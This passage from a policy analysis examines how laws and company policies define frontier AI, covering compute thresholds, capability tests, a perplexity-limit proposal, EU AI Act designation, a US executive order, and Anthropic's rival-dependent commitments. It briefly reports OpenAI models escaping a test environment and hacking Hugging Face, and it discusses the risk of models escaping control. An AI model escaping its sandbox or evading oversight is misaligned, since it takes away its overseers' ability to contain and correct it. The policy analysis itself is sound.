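A threshold of 10^26 operations stays fixed, but by 2030 developers will be able to do more with that many operations, partly because of better algorithms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts wrote at the request of California's governor, listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among its examples of frontier models as of March 2025. That model has 32 billion parameters, so by the formula above it would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 26 times as many as the model in the earlier example. California's law therefore almost certainly wouldn't cover it.

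Another reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains abilities that would otherwise require a larger training run. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model in this and similar ways can reduce the compute required by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could then use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26. They also estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a model it has already trained, reduces compute by 20% to 76%. Maldonado noted for the Center for Data Innovation that New York's original act covered distilled models, but the amendments removed them.

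Developers can also shift compute from training to use. A model that spends longer on each question can often match a larger model that answers immediately. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per answer usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. They think even larger trades are possible for mathematics and programming. Using this much compute per answer would be prohibitively expensive for a service with millions of users, but a criminal who needs one good answer might be willing to pay for it.

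Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust the compute count for all these techniques, but they caution that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. The adjustments would also make the threshold less simple, because a developer would have to estimate how much compute it had saved, which training logs don't record.

Larger budgets and cheaper chips have the opposite effect, pushing more models over the threshold. Heim and Koessler list good reasons both to lower a compute threshold over time and to raise it, and they don't claim to know which will prevail.

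Officials kept raising the 1990s limits on supercomputer exports to avoid harming American manufacturers, but the controls still failed once their unit of measurement became obsolete. Training FLOP could become obsolete in a similar way if developers keep moving compute from training models to running them, and changing the threshold would not fix that. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to replace a metric as well as update its value.

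Agencies can sometimes act quickly. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of the Commerce Department's export bureau, which skipped the usual 30-day waiting period for a rule on AI chips in October 2023. But a law that lets an agency adjust a compute threshold may not let it replace compute with another measure.

### SB 1047 and its two kinds of protection

California legislators tried to keep a compute threshold from becoming outdated in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. As algorithms improved, developers would need less compute to reach that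 performance, so the law would cover smaller training runs. The performance standard would stay at its 2024 level regardless of what other developers built.

The clause would have required a developer to compare its planned model with the likely benchmark scores of a model above 10^26 operations, but no such model was publicly known when Pistillo and Villalobos checked Epoch AI's list on December 30, 2024. An agency could have helped by publishing an equivalent compute figure each year, but *Legal Considerations* warns that companies could challenge such figures in court if the statute didn't explicitly authorise them.

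The May draft also let developers exempt themselves from most of the bill's duties. To claim this "limited duty exemption", a developer had to give reasonable assurance that a covered model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. It could make this judgment before training the model, so a company that met the compute threshold could still exempt itself based on a prediction.

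The final version dropped the exemption and replaced the performance clause with a cost test. A model was now covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million, at market prices for cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

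The May version would have covered more models as algorithms improved, while the final version would have covered fewer as computing got cheaper. For example, a training run of just over 10^26 operations that cost $120 million in 2024 would no longer have counted once prices fell by a fifth. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

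In his veto message, Newsom said the key question was whether to base the threshold on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later, California enacted SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no test of the individual model's risk.

### What a developer must show about capability

Basing the threshold on capability avoids much of this drift, because an ability to help make a nerve agent is equally worrying whether the model took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that companies' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds because capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail,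 but no comparable records exist for advanced AI.

One convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. To conclude that it hasn't, a developer needs to establish that nobody with realistic resources could get the ability out of the model. The developer has to choose tasks that represent the threshold, then test the model with good tools, enough time and its refusals switched off. Otherwise, the model may have the ability but fail the test because it refused or because the testers didn't try the right methods.

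It also needs many attempts. A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true success rate of about 3%. At that rate, someone who could make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

A test result is therefore normally a lower bound on a model's ability, because a better team with other methods may get more out of the model. The main exception is a model that was trained on the test answers, whose score may overstate its ability. Results can also become outdated after release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, tools and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer who wants to claim that a model falls below a threshold therefore needs a safety margin, and there is no formula for how large it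 should be.

Dangerous abilities can also appear suddenly, because many attacks require a chain of successful steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of a successful cyberattack as the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages and a 50% chance at each, an attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the chance at each stage rises to 80%, it succeeds about 33% of the time. A model that almost never completes an attack in testing may be one moderate upgrade away from doing so regularly.

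Anterola and colleagues also compare how three leading companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks, and the differences are large:

- OpenAI's "High" level, from April 2025, describes what a model can do, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" level is more demanding and has no equivalent at the other two companies.
- Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, describes a result. A model crosses it by giving attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
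- Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The company had previously said that it could not yet specify one, and it then dropped the category while continuing to test for the ability.

The same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The two also require different evidence. OpenAI can test for its listed abilities in its own laboratory, while Google DeepMind also has to estimate how many attackers there are, what they could do without generative AI, and how much damage they would cause. A developer can't get those facts from its own records, so an outcome-based threshold lacks one of the main advantages of a fixed threshold.

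Outsiders are in a worse position because companies often rely on private tests. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold with a shared method of measurement. For cyberattacks, the method multiplies the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. It does this with and without AI, and the difference is the additional harm from AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 attacks a year each have a 2% chance of causing $10 million in damage, for an expected total of $200 million. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,200 and the chance of success to 5%, the expected damage rises to $600 million, so the additional harm is $400 million. The method then adjusts this result for how the developer releases the model, because anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public.

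This is a promising way to compare thresholds, but nobody could enforce it yet. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. For AI systems that automate AI research, they instead propose a threshold based on whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, which they think would cover the wording of all three companies.

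Capability thresholds in company policies are also less firmly fixed than thresholds in law. They don't change when rivals make progress, but the company that wrote them can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its cyber category.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed another kind of fixed threshold. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

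Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

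Before the later training stages begin, OpenAI runs this test on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

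A perplexity limit would capture progress that a FLOP threshold misses, because a better algorithm lowers a model's loss even if the number of operations stays the same. Perplexity is also a single number that developers can calculate as soon as pre-training ends, without designing tests for every dangerous ability.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures and two main objections. The first is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI might correspond to a quite different number at Anthropic. The second is that a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1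 scores 142.5, because o1 improved after pre-training.

The problem of different scales looks fixable. An independent body could keep a secret collection of code and test every company's models on it. It would have to measure loss per character or byte, since companies divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. A perplexity limit would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and a company could keep improving its models after pre-training without approaching the limit. The state laws handle this better because their count of 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning.

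A company could apply OpenAI's proposed limit using only its own records, as supporters of fixed thresholds want. But if the test consists of private code, nobody else can check the result. The Rupture Brief found that neither OpenAI essay includes outside verification, whereas Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

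## The case for designation by a public authority

Leading AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a developer that compares itself with its rivals sees only the models they have released. A public authority with access to every serious developer's models, including unreleased ones, could run the same tests on all of them and identify the most advanced. It would also have less at stake than the developer, which bears the expense of extra testing and delay if its model qualifies. Financial regulators designate important banks and insurers for similar reasons.

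The argument matters most for relative definitions, which depend on facts about other companies. An authority would still be useful under a fixed threshold, because it could decide for everyone questions such as whether repeated calculations count toward it.

### How the European Union classifies a model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that put "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" on the European market. These providers must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

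The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming mainly from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Providers would struggle to apply that relative test alone, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The relative test is still the legal standard, and the fixed threshold determines which providers have to argue about whether their models meet it. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* divides the work as follows.

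| Step | Who acts | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider, within two weeks | That the model meets the capability condition or will meet it |
| Rebuttal | Provider, with the notification | That the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk |
| Answer to the rebuttal | Commission | That the provider's arguments are not substantiated well enough |
| Designation | Commission, on its own initiative or after an expert alert | That the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent |
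| Reassessment | Provider, at least six months after designation | Objective, detailed and new reasons |

The two-week notification period can start before the model exists. Suppose a provider plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace over 90 days. The run will pass 10^25 operations on day 30, but the provider knows this as soon as it commits to the compute budget, so it may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

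A rebuttal has to rest on the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that the provider must argue from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Showing that few people use the model is therefore probably not enough. If the provider doesn't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the class, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

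The relative and fixed tests conflict for models just above the threshold. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations uses about a fiftieth of the compute of the leading models, if the EconoTimes figure of roughly 10^27 is right, so its provider could reasonably say that it doesn't match the most advanced models. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few successful rebuttals, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to accept rebuttals routinely or regulate many models that are far from the frontier. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more generally that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

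Below the threshold, the burden of identifying a model falls on the Commission. Suppose distillation lets a provider match the leading models with only 5 × 10^24 operations. The provider still has to notify, because the duty follows from the capability test and the compute figure only creates a presumption. But it might honestly not know that its model meets the test, since it couldn't tell from its training logs. The Commission would then have to find the model and make the case for designating it.

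The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces the Act's explanation that these alerts supplement monitoring by the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the rules. The Commission then applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a fairly small model that works well as an agent could qualify. A model could also qualify largely because of its reach, even if it is less capable than the leading models.

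Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can later ask for a reassessment. Progress by rivals seems like a good reason to ask, since the basic definition is relative. However, the article has no similar provision for models that entered the class through the compute presumption.

### The procedure by late 2026

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission can now demand access to a model for testing, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

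The Commission doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, and no designation or successful rebuttal is publicly known. But the AI Office must have a working list. On August 24 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, including extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the list were public, researchers could compare it with independent estimates such as Epoch AI's and point out missing models.

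The alert system is very unlikely to have worked in the first year. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be better placed than the panel to report a model that a company has not disclosed.

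The threshold is still 10^25. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) says the Commission's research arm published six relevant reports in October 2025, including work on compute thresholds and on a model's reach as a criterion. But DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which covers the Commission's guidance up to July 2026, still lists the July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models.

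In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If they are right, Europe has so far relied mostly on self-assessment, with designation as a backup.

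### Selection under the American executive order

The Trump administration took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026. The order calls for a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models more broadly, and it doesn't require a licence, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). It asks for up to 30 days of access before release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

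Under the order, national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Reddy writes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. Because the benchmark covers hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would presumably not qualify.

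Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay secret but argues that the government should publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the director's decision process. A critic in the LessWrong forum discussion *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance. Researchers might therefore not know whether the order covers the model they are training.

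The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank uses the Bletchley summit's relative definition to describe the covered models. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it moves with the best models or stays fixed.

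The government made its most important choices that summer before the framework was finished. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to remove them from public access until July 1. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order came three days after Fable 5's launch and links it to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

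Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials had picked these models one at a time, with no public rule by which another developer could judge whether its model might be next. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

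In one respect, the American approach comes closer than Europe's to the ideal of an authority that can see unreleased models. OpenAI showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear how the law applied when OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on this gap.

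### Who would decide under the federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would give an American regulator a legal basis for such decisions. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Tech Policy Press reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act relies on transparency duties, independent audits and security testing.

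Who decides coverage would matter most under the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If developers decided which models were advanced, a company that wrongly judged its model to be ordinary would release it without asking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model before its release. But like the Illinois auditors, they would never reach a company that wrongly thinks the law doesn't cover it. The audits in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also miss such a company unless someone other than the developer decides which companies need an audit.

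The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer that wrongly classed itself as outside the Act would mainly avoid evaluation. That is still a serious gap, because the government can hardly block a dangerous model it has never examined.

Who decides whether a developer counts as frontier depends partly on the form of the definition. A developer can apply a compute cutoff itself, but a capability definition leaves more of the decision to the regulator, as Sexton's proposal for federal designation does.

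### Speed and expertise

Critics of designation worry that officials will be too slow. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal. For models above 10^25, the presumption limits the harm from delay, since a slow answer mainly hurts a provider whose harmless model is waiting to be exempted from the rules. Delay is more dangerous below the threshold, where a provider may do nothing until the Commission acts. Governments can move quickly. GPT-5.6 was reportedly approved 12 days after its limited preview, but officials didn't have to apply published criteria in that case.

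Limited expertise is a harder problem. According to Uuk's October newsletter, the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Kumar and Manning forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, or between one and three for each member of the unit, on top of their other work. The presumption helps here too, because the unit can concentrate on rebuttals and models that somebody has reported.

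Audits are limited by access, data and computing power as well as by the number of staff. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulated audits that varied the auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of questions it could ask the model, and the size of the neural network it used to analyse the answers. In one experiment, the auditor had to measure how differently small models treated two groups of people, and additional questions and computing power helped more than access. In another, a developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive.

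Neither task involves ranking frontier models, so the results apply only loosely here. They suggest that an authority could compare honest developers' models with ordinary access and ample compute, but would need to inspect a model's internals if it suspected manipulation.

Outside investigators often get less access. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation of the Hugging Face attack was done by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved. The Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law.

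### Legal limits on American agencies

An American regulator would face a problem that the Commission doesn't, because the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws, but they now follow an agency's interpretation only if it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010, the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today, the judges would decide for themselves which definition fitted the law better, unless they found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term. If Congress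 regulated "frontier models" without saying who should define them, judges could end up deciding which models count. In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan mentioned rules on AI development as a matter on which courts would now "play a commanding role".

Congress can avoid most of this by explicitly telling an agency to define the term and update the definition. But a broad instruction may not be enough under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical law that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for frontier status. The department uses compute thresholds for ten years, until a new kind of system reaches cutting-edge ability with little compute. If the department then added a capability threshold, a sceptical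 court might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised this expansion.

Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates rulemaking power. The standard has been easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect the court to become stricter. *Legal Considerations* appeared soon after the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, and later rulings may have made a stricter standard more or less likely.

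A statute could borrow from the EU by stating the relative standard and the criteria, setting a compute figure as a presumption, and explicitly allowing the agency to change both the figure and the metric. It could also let the agency designate individual models, so that one unusual system wouldn't require a new general rule. Companies could still sue over each designation.

An executive order can't substitute for such a law. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the president would have needed statutory authority to create a mandatory licensing system in June, and that the order doesn't invoke any. It adds that courts would quickly stop an attempt to run such a system.

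### Political misuse

Officials who decide which models face restrictions can use that power to reward friends and punish opponents. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but denying access to the Democratic National Committee.

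The Defense Department's legal and political dispute with Anthropic, under way since February, made these fears more concrete. The administration wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that this feud explains the export controls better than any fear of the model. The evidence for that is circumstantial, and the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published criteria or reasons, outsiders have little basis for judging why the government acted.

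Supporters of designation can reply that letting developers decide their own frontier status wouldn't have protected Anthropic, since the Commerce Department acted without any designation law. A good law might restrain officials more than no law would. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The EU's procedure already includes public criteria and a right to reassessment, and its list of models would be another safeguard if the Commission published it.

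Such protections work better against formal orders than against informal pressure. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when the government asked, so there was no order for a court to review. A designation law would prevent this only if officials used its procedure instead of making private requests.

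## The case for commitments that depend on rivals

A company's own safety policy binds only that company, while a law on frontier models can bind every developer in its jurisdiction. A company that adopts such a policy may therefore fall behind rivals that promise nothing. Some leading developers have responded by making commitments that depend on what their rivals do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a detailed argument for commitments that depend on rivals. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem.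 It therefore separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to stay in line with that list only if it is well ahead of its rivals or they are equally careful.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this reasoning. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when it moves quickly itself, but only 60% when a rival does, then by its own estimates stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

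That comparison assumes that nobody follows the company's example. Suppose instead that stopping has a probability q of persuading every rival to slow down too, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping then gives a 0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) chance of a good outcome, which is better than the 80% from carrying on if q exceeds about 57%. If the company has overestimated its own safety, and carrying on gives only a 70% chance, the break-even point falls to about 29%. The case for carrying on therefore depends heavily on how much safer the company is than its rivals, and every company in the race can believe that it is safer than the others.

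### When marginal risk is a good argument

Commitments of this kind rest on the idea of marginal risk, which works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that could help someone make a chemical weapon, and none has safeguards. If only one company adds them, it achieves almost nothing, because a criminal can use any of the other four models. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is close to zero, although the five together create all of the risk. An agreement among all five to add safeguards would solve the problem.

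"Someone else is already doing it" is a much weaker excuse for training a model that might escape control than for releasing one that answers chemistry questions. Suppose each developer of a very powerful model has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it, with catastrophic results. With four such developers, the combined risk is about 3.9%, and a fifth raises it to 4.9%. The fifth developer adds almost its full 1%, even though the other four are already taking the same risk.

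A careful developer can reply that its models would also help contain other people's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument, saying he expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. In the example, a fifth developer would have to reduce the danger from the other four by about a quarter to offset the danger it adds. This is possible, but the developer would need to show that its models would have that effect.

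Anthropic's policy restricts the use of marginal risk, though it doesn't distinguish between misuse and accidents in this way. If Anthropic finds that the industry's models create a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument about other developers plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it.

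### From an emergency exception to the default

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic could imagine loosening these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

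The second version, in October 2024, had a footnote with a broader exception that an ordinary competitor could trigger. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. The stated reason was marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. If it did lower them, the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

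Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, lets the company carry on unless the evidence about its rivals obliges it to stop, so uncertainty about them favours continuing. Earlier versions required it to stop unless a rival's behaviour justified carrying on. Anthropic made this change in anticipation of a situation in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen".

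Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. In May 2025, the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Someone who joined Anthropic after reading that summary could reasonably have expected the company to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

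Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defended the new version on the day of its release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in every version that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast".

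Karnofsky is right about the text, and the 2024 footnote in particular was a fair warning. But the earlier exceptions applied only if someone else did something dangerous, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before identifying any such act. Supporters of the change can still argue that a company shouldn't leave a promise in its policy if it expects to break it. That is a good reason to rewrite the policy, but it doesn't help people who had already acted on the old one.

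The change also matters for regulation. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's and New York's laws and for the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so when a company makes its promises conditional, the state has less to enforce.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy contains the commitments that depend on rivals. The two stronger ones concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by automation.

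| Scenario | What Anthropic must know about rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if needed |
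| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The lead scenario is the closest remaining commitment to the old promise to pause. To apply it, Anthropic needs evidence about models that its competitors haven't released or even trained. The policy also doesn't define "soon". If a competitor is three months behind, Anthropic is in the lead if "soon" means one month, but not if it means six.

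The scenario is easier to leave than to enter. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" to conclude that it must delay, but the duty ends when it no longer *believes* that it has a significant lead. A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and treats anything above one month as significant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the duty ends after about three months, even if the safeguards aren't ready.

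Anthropic promises to have strong safety measures if its competitors do. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of such measures at every competitor that has a highly capable model or is close to having one. A single competitor can therefore stop the promise from applying, either by being careless or by keeping its safeguards secret. Even a sensible company would hesitate to publish much of the relevant information in full, such as how well it protects its model weights from its own staff.

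General upleveling is the easiest promise to apply, because Anthropic needs to know about only one rival and one safeguard. If a competitor published a better method for blocking requests about biological weapons, for example, Anthropic could test it and estimate the cost. The promise is correspondingly weak, because Anthropic can keep releasing models while it works on the improvement and does not have to adopt the safeguard if it would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor.

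Neither of the promises to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards, which is the situation the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic would still have its company-level plans, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It doesn't promise to pause in cases outside the appendix, but it says that it "would strongly consider pausing".

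Anthropic itself decides which scenario it is in. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and the officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. A third party reviews compliance about once a year, but checks procedures, not whether the company's conclusions were right. Outside experts also review some risk reports, but the policy requires those reports to include an analysis of competitors only when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. A company that wrongly concluded it had no lead might therefore never have to publish its reasons.

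Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It would ultimately prefer third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. In that respect, its policy is a temporary substitute for designation by a public authority.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

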